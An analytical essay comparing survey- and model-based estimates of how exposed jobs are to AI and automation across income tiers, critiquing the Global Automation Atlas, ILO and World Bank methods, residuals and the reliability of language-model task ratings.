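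Changes over time give some further evidence. PIAAC ran its first cycle between 2011 and 2018 and its second in 2022 and 2023, and 13 high-income countries have detailed data from both. Average exposure rose in 12 of them, most in Slovakia and Italy, and tended to rise more where it had been lower. Hungary was the exception, but it was first surveyed in 2017 or 2018, so it had only about half as long to change as most of the others.

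The abilities had the same AI scores in both cycles, so the rise comes from changes in work rather than improvements in AI. The spread of computers accounts for the largest part of the rise, and a general upward trend in all occupations contributes about half as much. Changes in job mix matter slightly in Italy and Spain and hardly at all elsewhere. This supports the view that task content changes with technology, but only for rich countries, where few people were still leaving farming.

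### Which countries have survey data

Of the 53 surveyed countries, 34 are high-income, nine are upper-middle-income and ten are lower-middle-income or poorer: Armenia, Bolivia, Georgia, Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. None is in the low-income tier as Gmyrek and colleagues list it. When Lewandowski and colleagues write of low-income countries, their evidence comes from countries such as Ghana and Kenya. The regressions behind the table above include even fewer poor countries, because they leave out Laos, the Philippines and Sri Lanka for missing data.

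The surveys also differ in that STEP mostly asks whether workers do something at all, while PIAAC asks how often they do it. Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure in the PIAAC countries using only the questions and answers available in STEP. The resulting country ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from the full survey. Changing the questionnaire therefore noticeably changes the ranking, and comparisons between rich and poor countries usually rely on different questionnaires.

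For another 55 countries, including India, Brazil, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the team predicted exposure from national statistics. They fitted a separate regression for each of eight broad occupational groups. They chose predictors, such as internet use, university enrolment and urbanisation, by how well they forecast exposure in a country left out of the sample. The R-squared ranges from 0.84 for managers to 0.25 for elementary workers. The team made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, such as Burundi and Ethiopia. The surveyed and predicted countries together account for about 89% of world employment.

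All eight regressions use GDP per capita as a predictor, so India's score is what one would expect from a country with its income, internet use and schooling, regardless of what Indian accountants actually do. Such scores are useful for world totals but of little use for judging how closely exposure follows income, because the method has already placed the predicted countries near the line relating the two. Only the surveyed countries can show departures from that line that the national statistics would not predict.

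The world totals depend heavily on these predictions. High-income countries have 25.9% of the jobs in the data but 59.1% of the most exposed quarter of jobs. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40.2% of all jobs but 16.7% of the most exposed quarter. The figure for India, by far the largest country in that group, is not based on a survey.

### Exposed workers without internet access

Gmyrek and colleagues wrote their paper as a background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). They start from the fixed-score estimate that about 32% of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. Before any correction, exposure rises with GDP per capita mainly because of jobs that AI could largely automate, which make up about 8% of employment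 worldwide. Jobs in which AI would more probably assist the worker make up about 17%, and their share differs much less between rich and poor countries. The World Bank's report shows a similar pattern. According to its figures, as given in Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026), AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income ones, whereas the share of jobs at risk of automation differs more than threefold between the two groups.

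The first correction removes exposed workers who have no internet access. It uses household surveys from 49 countries with 43% of world employment, 31 of which record internet access. For the other 18, including India, Pakistan and Ethiopia, Gmyrek and colleagues used a model to predict each person's access from age, education, occupation and national conditions. The model was right for 83% of the people whose access they could check.

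Correcting for internet access changes almost nothing in high-income countries. In Switzerland and Singapore, all workers with exposed jobs are online. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so the corrected figure is 1.2%. Access can also differ widely between countries within the same occupation. Shop assistants are 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

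Mali is an extreme case, and Gmyrek and colleagues show the tiers as a whole only in charts. Their exercise covers seven low-income countries with about a third of that tier's employment, and access in three of the seven is predicted rather than recorded. Still, the direction is clear, and the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* also reports that missing electricity and internet reduce exposure further, particularly in low-income countries.

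Most of the reduction falls on jobs that AI could assist. Of the 441.8 million people in these jobs in the surveyed countries, 66.9 million (15.1%) lack internet access. Clerks and professionals in poor countries are much more likely to have it. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in jobs with a high risk of automation, and 72% of these graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries could feel the disruption from AI before the productivity gains, although under 3% of workers are in the group at risk.

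The correction measures access imperfectly because it relies on questions about connections at home in the Latin American and West African surveys, and about device use outside work in PIAAC. A secretary with a computer in the office but no internet at home may therefore count as unconnected, while a driver who owns a smartphone counts as connected even if the phone is no use for the job.

Internet access is a better guide to whether workers can use AI themselves than to whether someone else can replace them with it. An employer or a customer abroad can automate a task even if the worker never goes online. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace where firms, mostly in rich countries, hire freelancers, mostly in developing ones. After the launch of ChatGPT, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39%. In this case, the clients'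 access to AI mattered.

### Adjusting the ILO scores for task content

For the second correction, Gmyrek and colleagues use PIAAC surveys from 31 countries and STEP surveys from 15. They measure four aspects of each occupation in each country: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work (reading and solving hard problems) and non-routine interpersonal work (such as negotiating or training people). They fit smooth curves that relate these measures to the ILO's exposure scores, and replace each occupation's fixed score with the one the curves predict from its tasks in that country. An occupation that has a high ILO score but involves little computer use in Ghana gets a lower score there.

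The adjusted country averages follow income much more closely than the original ones, and they differ more from one another. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Gmyrek and colleagues do not report the average change by income tier. Neither survey covers a low-income country, so that tier has no adjustment, and the only evidence for the poorest countries is the internet correction.

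The tasks done under the same job title seem to differ little between fairly rich countries, which suggests that job titles are a reasonable guide to tasks when comparing them. Seven countries (Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain) have PIAAC data for detailed occupations, and the relationship between exposure scores and tasks is similar in all of them. Workers in less exposed occupations use computers less in Poland than in Belgium, but the difference is smaller in more exposed occupations. Chileans do more interpersonal work at every level of exposure.

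The data are weaker for the poorer countries. On average, 38% of STEP respondents did not answer the questions about reading, so Gmyrek and colleagues did not use the STEP answers about tasks directly. They followed Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), who used PIAAC to estimate how each type of task relates to computer use, then predicted STEP workers' tasks from their answers about computers. So for the STEP countries, the finding that people in developing countries do less analytical work in the same occupation means that they use computers less. Caunedo and colleagues found that the predictions correlate strongly with measures built from the original STEP answers, which makes the method more credible, but the tasks are still predicted rather than directly observed.

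The two teams' results are also less independent than they look, because Gmyrek and colleagues use STEP data from all 12 countries for which Lewandowski and colleagues rely on that survey. If the STEP surveys misrepresent work in poor countries, both results are biased in the same direction.

Gmyrek and colleagues report the two corrections separately and never combine them, so they do not count a missing computer twice.

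### Past adoption in the survey answers

A bookkeeper who adds up invoices by hand will report no spreadsheet work and get a lower exposure score. But this task is easy to automate, and it may be easier to automate in her office than in one that automated it years ago. Survey-based exposure scores may therefore be low in poor countries partly because those countries adopted computers late.

The way Lewandowski and colleagues built their index supports this objection. Email use enters the formula for 31 of the 35 abilities, while how often someone calculates prices, costs or budgets, which can be done without a computer, enters only five. It is therefore not surprising that computer use is the main correlate of exposure. The link is even closer in the adjustment by Gmyrek and colleagues, where computer use determines every task measure in the STEP countries.

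Lewandowski and colleagues discuss a narrower version of the problem, which is that AI might already have removed some exposed tasks from American jobs, or added tasks that complement it, and either would distort the coefficients. They consider the distortion negligible because most of the surveys predate ChatGPT. That resolves the concern about AI but not about ordinary computers, which had been changing office work for decades by then, at very different speeds in different countries.

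Another problem is that the STEP interviews in Ghana and Kenya took place more than ten years ago, and many offices there have changed since. Exposure rose within a decade even in countries as computerised as Germany and South Korea. The gap between rich and poor countries today could be smaller than 0.8 if poor countries have been catching up, or larger if they have not.

Still, at least part of the difference in task content seems to be real. PIAAC and STEP also cover supervising people, giving presentations, physical work and problems that need long thought, none of which requires a computer. Literacy, which accounts for about 10% of the variance between countries, is measured by a test, so it doesn't depend on the tools people use at work. People with more education are more exposed than others in the same occupation, even after controlling for computer use in their sector.

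How much the rest matters depends on whether exposure is meant to describe the next year or two or the next decade. An office without computers can't use a language model to process its invoices in the next year or two, so its low score is accurate for that period, though the score is low more because automation isn't feasible there than because of the tasks themselves. Over ten years, the same score could badly understate what is possible, because the office might go straight from paper to AI on a phone. An index without the questions on email, spreadsheets and programming would give some idea of how much of the 78% is due to missing tools, but Lewandowski and colleagues do not report one.

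## Which technologies, and whether they replace or assist workers

AI accounts for most of the difference in exposure between rich and poor countries in the Atlas, which also covers ordinary software and machinery. Garg and colleagues find that AI is material to 6% of all tasks in low-income countries and 43% in high-income ones, a sevenfold difference. Total exposure rises less than fourfold, from about 15% to 56%. Exposure that does not depend on AI therefore rises much less, from 9% or 10% of tasks to somewhere between 13% and 17%. (The second figure is a range because the AI percentages include a few tasks that AI can only help with, which do not count as exposed.)

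A task is AI-material if removing the trained model would change how the technology automates it. Payroll run by fixed-rule software is not AI-material, and neither is timetabling done by an ordinary optimisation program. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. A study that looks only at AI therefore misses most of what employers in poor countries could automate, and overstates the gap between rich and poor countries in exposure to automation as a whole.

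### Five technology channels

Garg and colleagues assign each exposed task to one of five channels:

| Channel | What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based workflow | Carries out fixed steps under explicit rules | Running a payroll |
| Physical execution | Moves or works on objects | Picking goods in a warehouse |
| Information transformation | Turns text, speech or forms into new content | Translating a document |
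| Planning and control | Chooses or updates a schedule, route or setting | Dispatching delivery vans |
| Inference and scoring | Predicts, classifies or detects | Spotting defective parts |

A task's channel depends on its final output. A dispatch system that forecasts demand to choose routes belongs to planning, and a robot that finds parts with a camera belongs to physical execution. Any channel can involve AI, though AI is less often central to rule-based software and machinery than to the other three.

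Rule-based software accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in the low-income tier, but its share drops to about 40% in the lower-middle tier and to roughly a quarter in the high-income one. Much of what it could take over is simple office work. In Burundi, for example, the Atlas rates calculating the costs on bills and commissions as exposed because standard business software can do the arithmetic. The share of exposed tasks accounted for by physical machinery rises from about 5% in low-income countries to 25% in high-income ones.

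Rule-based software accounts for a smaller share of total exposure in rich countries, but total exposure is so much higher there that this software could take over roughly 14% of all tasks, compared with about 8% in low-income countries. Exposure to machinery rises far more steeply, from below 1% of all tasks to about 14%. Exposure to the other three channels combined rises from about 7% to 28%.

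Low wages are one reason machinery has such a small share in poor countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, automated cutting and sewing equipment has existed for decades, but Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use it because labour there costs less. Shops without checkouts are also rare in developing countries because a cashier earns less than the sensors, software and maintenance would cost. The Atlas takes such costs into account, and some of its largest differences between poor and rich countries are in manual occupations. For example, 7% of food preparation assistants' work is exposed in low-income countries and 66% in high-income ones, a much larger difference than for office clerks.

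Data on robot use provide some outside support for the ratings of machinery. Across 23 European countries, the physical exposure of manufacturing work correlates at 0.69 with the share of manufacturers that use industrial robots. None of these countries is in the low-income tier, so the comparison does not test that end of the gradient.

The sevenfold rise in AI-material exposure is probably too steep, as the ratings for billing clerks show. In low-income countries, 69% of their tasks are exposed and AI is material to only 10% of those, so about 62% of their tasks could be automated without AI. In high-income countries, 95% of their tasks are exposed but AI is material to 65% of those, so the share that could be automated without AI falls to 33%. By the Atlas's own test, this share should not fall, because software that can prepare a bill without a trained model in a poor country can also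 do so in a rich one. The language model that made the ratings may simply associate rich countries with AI. The ratings for bank tellers do not have this problem, since about 60% of their work could be automated without AI in both tiers.

### Replacement and assistance in the Atlas

Garg and colleagues also rate whether technology would mainly replace labour in an exposed task (substitution) or mainly assist a worker who remains central to it (augmentation). A third label, "both", covers tasks where either is plausible and the outcome depends on the worker's skills or on how the employer organises the work. Rostering software, for example, can replace most routine scheduling work. In food-safety monitoring, technology can flag risks while an inspector still makes the judgement.

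The averages below are calculated from the Atlas's published figures for regions and income tiers, with every country counted equally. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Income tier | Exposed, % of all tasks | Replace only, % of exposed | Both, % of exposed | Assist only, % of exposed | Replace only, % of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 45 | 48 | 5 | 7 |
| Lower-middle | 33 | 36 | 56 | 8 | 12 |
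| Upper-middle | 48 | 36 | 54 | 10 | 17 |
| High | 56 | 37 | 53 | 10 | 21 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that automation in poorer countries is more concentrated in forms that replace labour. The table supports this only for the low-income tier, because the replace-only share of exposed tasks is 36% or 37% in each of the other three. As a share of all tasks, replacement is about three times as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

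The replace-only share is lower in the richer tiers because more tasks become exposed there, and technology could either replace or assist workers in most of these tasks. Garg and colleagues compare each task's usual label in neighbouring tiers. Between the low-income and lower-middle-income tiers, 21% of the unexposed tasks become exposed, and about seven in ten of these are labelled "both". Tasks that are already exposed do not shift towards assistance. Of those labelled replace-only in the low-income tier, 98% keep that label in the lower-middle-income tier, while 10% of the tasks labelled "both" become replace-only.

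Employers' choices could matter more than these differences between tiers. If they used technology to replace workers in every task labelled "both", replacement would cover about 95% of exposed work in low-income countries and 90% in high-income ones. If they used it to assist workers in all those tasks, replacement would cover only 45% and 37%.

### The World Bank's estimates for generative AI

The World Bank reports a greater risk of replacement in rich countries, where generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could complement, which make up 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and, as Himal Press reports, 18.7% in high-income ones.

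These estimates build on the study by Gmyrek and colleagues, who treat a job as open to automation if nearly all its tasks have high scores. If the average score is lower and the scores vary widely, they expect AI to assist the worker, who would keep the tasks that AI does badly. The scores only measure how far AI could automate each task, so Gmyrek and colleagues infer the potential for assistance from the spread. They cite some support for this inference in a 2025 study by Hampole and co-authors, who found in American data that demand for labour falls as a job's average exposure to AI increases, but rises as exposure varies more across its tasks.

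The World Bank compares high-income countries with all other countries together. The next table groups the Atlas's countries in the same way:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank: jobs open to automation, % of all jobs | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Atlas: replace-only tasks, % of all tasks | 13 | 21 |
| World Bank: jobs open to automation, % of exposed jobs | 22 | 43 |
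| Atlas: replace-only tasks, % of exposed tasks | 38 | 37 |

Both studies find that replaceable work makes up a larger share of all work in rich countries than in poor ones. They appear to disagree because the Atlas, by Garg and colleagues, emphasises shares of exposed tasks, while the World Bank reports shares of all jobs. The World Bank's gap is still wider, with a rich-to-poor ratio of 3.2 compared with 1.6 in the Atlas.

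The World Bank's figures and the Atlas differ on how exposed work divides between automation and assistance, even when both are expressed as shares of exposed jobs. In the World Bank's figures, automation's share is about twice as large in rich countries as in developing ones. In the Atlas, the share is nearly the same in both groups, and low-income countries taken alone have a higher share than rich ones.

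### Why the mixes differ

Part of the difference arises because the World Bank study counts jobs, while the Atlas counts tasks. Poor countries have few of the clerical jobs that AI could most fully automate, so automation is a small part of the World Bank's total there. The Atlas does not account for how many clerks a country has, so clerical tasks that software can take over strongly affect its mix of automation and assistance in low-income countries, where little else is exposed.

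The range of technologies covered also matters, though less than one might expect. Payroll clerks have one of the highest replacement shares in low-income countries. Over half of their tasks are exposed, 82% of those are replace-only, and AI is material to just 6%. The World Bank's estimates exclude ordinary payroll software but still include many clerical jobs, because generative AI could do the same work. The Atlas and the World Bank still disagree when the Atlas is restricted to AI. Garg and colleagues report that even AI-material exposure mostly means replacement in low- and middle-income countries, and that assistance is concentrated in a smaller group of mostly rich countries. The World Bank, by contrast, counts more than three jobs in developing countries that AI could complement for every one it could automate.

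The definitions of assistance differ even more. If a job has ten equally important tasks and AI could take over four completely but none of the others, the ILO's method would probably classify it as a job that AI would assist, because its task scores vary widely. Garg and colleagues would record four replace-only tasks and no assistance. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the worker keeps the job but loses four tasks.

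The Atlas also counts a task as exposed only if the technology saves labour. Tools that help without saving labour go into a separate category, which contains 24.1% of all task ratings, compared with 3.8% for assist-only exposure and 15.3% for replace-only exposure. If these tools counted as assistance, technology would assist workers in more tasks than it would replace them in across the 124 countries.

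The World Bank's split between jobs that AI could automate and jobs it could assist also depends on a cutoff. The Bank counts roughly the top quarter of occupations as exposed, and notes that a cutoff at the median occupation would give totals comparable to the IMF's. Lowering the cutoff would add occupations with lower scores, which would presumably raise the share of jobs that AI could assist.

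### How much assistance poor countries can expect

These differences in method probably account for most of the disagreement about replacement. They are less help in explaining whether AI could assist as large a share of workers in poor countries as in rich ones. The World Bank's estimates, 16.2% for poor countries and 18.7% for rich ones, suggest that the shares are close. But in the Atlas, assist-only exposure covers about 6% of tasks in high-income countries and less than 1% in low-income ones.

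The World Bank's near-equality is probably too optimistic for the poorest countries because it relies on fixed scores. When Gmyrek and colleagues correct for internet access, they mostly remove jobs that AI could assist, which moves their results towards the Atlas's. The World Bank points out that its estimates are also biased in the opposite direction, because they cover only existing tasks and not new ones that AI might make possible. For example, a farmer who has never had access to an agronomist could get advice by phone. The Atlas has the same limitation because its list of tasks is fixed.

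A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies by Huang and colleagues, reported by the World Bank, found that advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. In the other countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the World Bank's lower estimate of automation exposure in developing countries, but lower use of AI would produce the same pattern. Internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, while exposure is only about three times as high. Exposed workers in developing countries may still be affected despite the weak average effect. In South Asia, advertisements for the most exposed white-collar jobs that AI can readily replace have fallen by about 20%.

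There is less evidence on how AI assists workers in poor countries. In a study by Otis and colleagues, cited by the World Bank, small-business owners in Kenya received advice from the same AI assistant over WhatsApp. Businesses that had been doing well improved, while those that had been struggling did worse. The struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business, whereas the successful ones questioned the assistant until they got something more specific.

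## How much countries with similar incomes differ

Lower-middle-income countries in the Middle East and North Africa have 48% of tasks exposed on average in the Atlas, while those in sub-Saharan Africa have 27%. This 21-point gap is wider than the gap of about 15 points between the averages for the lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income tiers. Part of the 21 points reflects income differences within the tier, and the size of the rest depends on how it is measured.

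### Four ways to measure the residual

Researchers calculate residuals (actual minus predicted exposure) using at least four kinds of prediction, which can give the same country residuals of different sizes or even opposite signs.

The most direct way to predict a country's exposure from its income is to fit a straight line through all countries on a chart of exposure against the logarithm of GDP per capita. The residual is the country's vertical distance from that line. Comparing residuals comes closest to comparing countries with the same income, although the residuals are misleading if the real relationship is curved.

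A simpler way to predict a country's exposure is to use the average for its income tier. This requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between exposure and income, but it ignores income differences within a tier.

Garg and colleagues also used their language model to produce a benchmark for each income tier. They reran the prompt that had produced the country ratings (the written instructions to the model), but asked about a typical country in the tier instead of a named one. For each task, they subtracted this rating from the country's own rating, and then averaged the differences across tasks. This average measures how much the ratings change when the prompt names the country. Countries' distances from their tier's average must sum to zero, but these differences need not, because the model's typical country may be more or less exposed than the real ones are on average.

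A prediction of a country's exposure can also combine income with other national characteristics, such as schooling and internet use. The differences between countries that the prediction doesn't account for, which economists usually call unexplained variation, tend to shrink as more characteristics are added. Small unexplained variation therefore does not show that income itself explains most of the differences.

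Suppose a country has an income of $4,400 per person, just below the upper limit of the lower-middle tier, and 42% of its tasks are exposed. The table's tier average comes from the Atlas, and the line is a rough estimate from the Atlas's averages. The other two predictions are invented for illustration.

| Prediction based on | Predicted exposure | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the lower-middle-income tier | 33% | +9 points |
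| Line on the logarithm of income | 41% | +1 point |
| Model's rating of a typical lower-middle-income country | 38% | +4 points |
| Income, schooling and internet use together | 45% | −3 points |

The country's exposure is almost exactly what its income predicts, although it looks like an outlier compared with others in its income tier. If its schools and internet access are unusually good for its income, it may even be less exposed than one would expect from all three.

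### The spread within each tier

The next table gives average exposed-task shares by region and tier, with the number of countries in brackets. Every country counts equally.

| Region | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | – | 32% (6) | 53% (4) | 58% (6) |
| Europe and Central Asia | – | 37% (3) | 51% (7) | 56% (24) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | – | 32% (4) | 47% (11) | 57% (3) |
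| Middle East and North Africa | 16% (2) | 48% (4) | 39% (4) | 56% (6) |
| North America | – | – | – | 57% (2) |
| South Asia | 14% (1) | 38% (5) | – | – |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15% (16) | 27% (13) | 51% (1) | – |
| All regions | 15% (19) | 33% (35) | 48% (27) | 56% (41) |

Regional averages differ by 21 points in the lower-middle tier and 14 in the upper-middle tier, but by only 2 points in each of the other tiers. Individual countries differ more. The highest figure in the Atlas, China's 61.6%, is in the upper-middle tier. The lowest, South Sudan's 3.3%, is 12 points below the low-income average and less than a quarter of it. The low-income tier looks uniform partly because exposure there is so low that large relative differences amount to only a few points.

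Ten of the 19 regional averages cover four countries or fewer. The 51% for upper-middle-income sub-Saharan Africa comes from a single country, as does the 14% for low-income South Asia (Afghanistan). In the Middle East and North Africa, changing one lower-middle-income country's exposure by 20 points would move that group's average by 5 points. The 27% for lower-middle-income sub-Saharan Africa is more dependable because it covers 13 countries.

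Much of the difference between regions comes from the eight middle-income countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Without them, the range of regional averages falls from 21 points to 11 among lower-middle-income countries and from 14 to 6 among upper-middle-income countries.

The kind of exposure also differs among countries in the same tier, most of all in the low-income tier. The share of exposed tasks that technology would only replace or only assist, rather than a mixture of the two, ranges from roughly 40% to 60% among low-income countries and from 45% to 49% among high-income ones. In the poorest countries these shares are based on relatively few tasks (about 620 in South Sudan), so reclassifying a small number of tasks can change the shares noticeably.

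### Income differences within a tier

The World Bank groups countries into tiers by gross national income per head. In its classification for fiscal year 2025, low-income countries had at most $1,145 a head in 2023, lower-middle-income countries had $1,146 to $4,515, upper-middle-income countries had $4,516 to $14,005, and high-income countries had more. Incomes can therefore differ by a factor of nearly four within the lower-middle tier and about three within the upper-middle tier. In the high-income tier, they range from about $14,000 to around $100,000.

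Income differences alone could make a country at the top of the lower-middle tier about 16 points more exposed than one at the bottom. This rough estimate comes from comparing the lower-middle and upper-middle tiers, whose midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about $2,300 and $8,000, a difference of 1.8 doublings. Average exposure is about 15 points higher in the upper-middle tier, so if the countries in each tier are centred on its midpoint, exposure rises by roughly 8 points per doubling of income.

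Among lower-middle-income countries, most of those in the Middle East and North Africa rank near the top in exposure, while many in sub-Saharan Africa rank near the bottom. If the first group is about twice as rich as the second, income accounts for about 8 of the 21 points between them, leaving 13 unexplained by income.

### The Middle East and China

Average exposure is lower in the upper-middle-income countries of the Middle East and North Africa (39%) than in the region's lower-middle-income countries (48%). The World Bank places four countries from the region in the upper-middle tier: Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Algeria and Iran moved up from the lower-middle tier only in July 2024, so the two groups are closer in income than one would expect from their labels.

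The upper-middle-income group is 9 points below its tier average, and the lower-middle-income group is 15 points above its own. If exposure instead rises by 8 points with each doubling of GDP per capita, the predictions are about 44% for the first group and 40% for the second, assuming plausible incomes of $5,500 and $4,000 a head. The first group is then about 5 points below its prediction and the second about 8 points above. Comparing countries with their tier average nearly doubles both gaps, but a difference between the groups remains after accounting for income.

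Oil wealth alone cannot explain the low figure. All four upper-middle-income countries rely heavily on oil and gas, but so do most of the region's high-income countries, which average 56%.

China's exposure is 14 points above the average for its income tier and 5 points above the high-income average. Its tier's average is too low a benchmark, because China's income, about $13,400 a head in 2023, was close to the high-income threshold. If exposure rises 8 points with each doubling of income, a country with China's income would have an exposure of about 54%, roughly 8 points below China's. That gap is probably somewhat larger in reality, because exposure seems to rise more slowly with income among richer countries.

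China's exposure is also high for its region. The four upper-middle-income countries in East Asia and the Pacific average 53%, so the three besides China must average about 50%.

The difference is especially large for tasks in the Atlas's highest exposure category, where technology could take over a large share of the work. According to the Global Automation Atlas's online profile *China*, 19.3% of tasks in China are in this category. The average is about 8% for upper-middle-income countries and 14% for high-income ones. The most exposed occupations in China include bank tellers and billing clerks, which also rank high elsewhere, so China differs more in how much work is exposed than in which jobs are most exposed.

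### Why 93% becomes 11%

Garg and colleagues tested how well they could predict a country's mean exposure from national characteristics, including GDP per capita, internet use, schooling, capital per worker and the quality of government. Mean exposure is the average of a country's task ratings, which run from 0 (no realistic prospect of automation) to 3 (technology could take over a large share of the work). The exposed-task share is the share of tasks rated 2 or 3.

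Together, these characteristics account for about 93% of the variation in mean exposure, but only about 11% of the variation left after subtracting the tier average from each country's exposure. For replace-only exposure, the share falls from 92% to 19%.

Most of the 93% therefore comes from differences between rich and poor countries, which are weak evidence about why countries with similar incomes differ.

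The 11% probably understates how much the characteristics explain within tiers, because the team appears to have removed tier averages from exposure but not from the characteristics. It therefore doesn't show that the other 89% is random, or that schooling and institutions hardly matter within tiers. Suppose internet use perfectly explained the differences in exposure within tiers, but 90% of the variation in internet use was between tiers. Regressing the exposure residuals on internet use would give an R-squared of only 10%, because the variation between tiers would be unrelated to the residuals. If the team removed tier averages from both variables, the R-squared would be 100%. Using several characteristics can reduce this distortion, but removing the averages from exposure alone can never overstate their contribution.

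The characteristics alone explain 93% of the variation in exposure, which suggests that they explain more than 11% of the variation within tiers. If tiers alone accounted for 85% of the total variation, they would leave 15 points unexplained. Tiers and characteristics together would leave at most about 7 points, so the characteristics would have to explain at least 8 of those 15 points, or just over half. They could explain as little as 11% of the variation within tiers only if tiers alone accounted for about 92% of the total or more, which seems unlikely given how much middle-income countries differ.

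Both published figures are also adjusted R-squared values, which include a penalty for each predictor. Only 68 of the 124 countries have data for all nine characteristics in the main analysis. With 68 countries and nine predictors, an adjusted value of 11% corresponds to about 23% before the penalty.

A comparison with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, also suggests that differences within income tiers are systematic. Garg and colleagues find that the index's correlation with the share of tasks that are AI-material is 0.72 among low-income countries, 0.84 in the lower-middle tier, 0.90 in the upper-middle tier and 0.50 among high-income countries. At 0.84, the index accounts for about 70% of the variation within the lower-middle tier.

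Income explains some of this too, because the richer countries in a tier tend to be better prepared for AI. GDP per capita explains about 85% of the variation in the AI-material share across all countries, while national income explains 77% of the variation in the fixed-score index. After the team removed the effect of GDP per capita from both the AI-material share and the preparedness index, the correlation between them was 0.42. Preparedness therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation that GDP per capita leaves unexplained, or less than 3% of the total.

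## Whether the residual is real

In the Atlas, China's exposed-task share is about 8 points higher than its income predicts, while the share in the upper-middle-income countries of the Middle East and North Africa is about 5 points lower than theirs predicts. Both residuals depend on ratings by a language model. Garg and colleagues gave the model the task and the country's name but no data on wages, electricity, machinery or internet access, so everything it used about the country came from its training.

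The main objection is that the model may only be reproducing what people have written about a country's wealth and reputation. If its training data includes many texts about Chinese factories and payment apps, it may overestimate automation in ordinary Chinese workplaces. It may underestimate automation in Iraqi and Libyan workplaces because so much writing about those countries concerns war. The residuals would then partly measure how a country's reputation differs from what its income would suggest.

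A country's reputation can also be accurate. War and sanctions make it harder for firms to buy equipment, so a model that has learned this is using relevant information. But what it has learned also has to be right about the differences between countries with similar incomes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random rating mistakes could not produce a residual of 8 points, because each country has 18,797 ratings and mistakes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. If one rating in five were wrong, and the model were as likely to wrongly call a task exposed as to wrongly call it unexposed, each country would have about 3,760 mistakes. The two kinds would typically differ in number by no more than about 60, which would change the country's total by about a third of a percentage point.

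Errors don't cancel out when they all go in the same direction. If the model slightly overestimates how likely Chinese employers are to have good machinery and software, it will repeat that error across many tasks. To create the whole of China's residual, it would have to misrate about 1,500 tasks, or 8% of the list, in the same direction. Across all countries, 58% of ratings are at one of the two levels on either side of the line between unexposed and exposed, so a small bias about a country could move many tasks across it.

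The ratings do seem to depend heavily on a general view of each country. Garg and colleagues found that differences between occupations account for 48.8% of the variation in exposure across 923 occupations and 124 countries, and differences between countries account for 43.9%. Only the remaining 7.3% is specific to an occupation in a particular country. The model therefore mostly rates all the occupations in a country higher or lower together. Low wages and unreliable electricity would also lower exposure across a country's occupations, so the pattern is compatible with both sound and biased ratings.

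### Checks on the ratings themselves

To see whether the results depend on the choice of model, Garg and colleagues had a second one, from a different company, rate 18,169 of the tasks with the same instructions. It agreed with the first as follows:

| What the models rated | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Exposed or not exposed | 75.1% |
| Exact level of exposure, out of four | 48.1% |
| Technology channel | 61.8% |
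| AI-material or not | 72.3% |
| Replace, assist or both (exposed tasks only) | 48.5% |

The 75.1% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models that rated similar shares of tasks as exposed would agree on at least half of them by chance. Most disagreements were small, with 95% of paired ratings within one level of each other. The second model used the extremes of the scale less often, so it would probably put fewer Chinese tasks in the highest category than the Atlas does. The low agreement on whether technology would replace or assist workers makes the Atlas's figures for that split less reliable than its figures for total exposure.

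The team then reworded the instructions three ways and had the original model rate 1,000 tasks again with each version. Between 84.3% and 88.7% of tasks kept the same exposed or unexposed status. The changes in the remaining tasks matter for the level of exposure, but less for comparisons between countries, since the ratings for every country used the same instructions.

Both checks tested how the models rate a task in a generic workplace, without naming a country, so they did not test the differences between China and Thailand, or Algeria and Egypt. Two models could agree perfectly on generic tasks and still rate tasks in Algeria quite differently. Their ratings for Algeria could also be wrong in the same way, because the models were trained on much the same public text. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models can reflect shared errors.

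A further check did use ratings of named countries. The second model was given the first model's short explanation for each of 1,000 ratings and predicted whether the task had been rated exposed, and it was right 99% of the time. The ratings therefore fit their explanations, but the check would miss a factual error about a country, because the explanation and the rating would both reflect it.

The model's explanations do at least vary with the country. The team compared 18,797 pairs of explanations, each covering the same task in a rich country and a poor one, and found that only 0.4% were nearly identical. For securities trading, the explanation was algorithmic execution in Australia and the lack of electronic markets in Burundi. This contrast is sensible, but anyone who knew only that Burundi is very poor could have guessed it. An explanation based on something true of Burundi but not of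 Malawi would be more telling.

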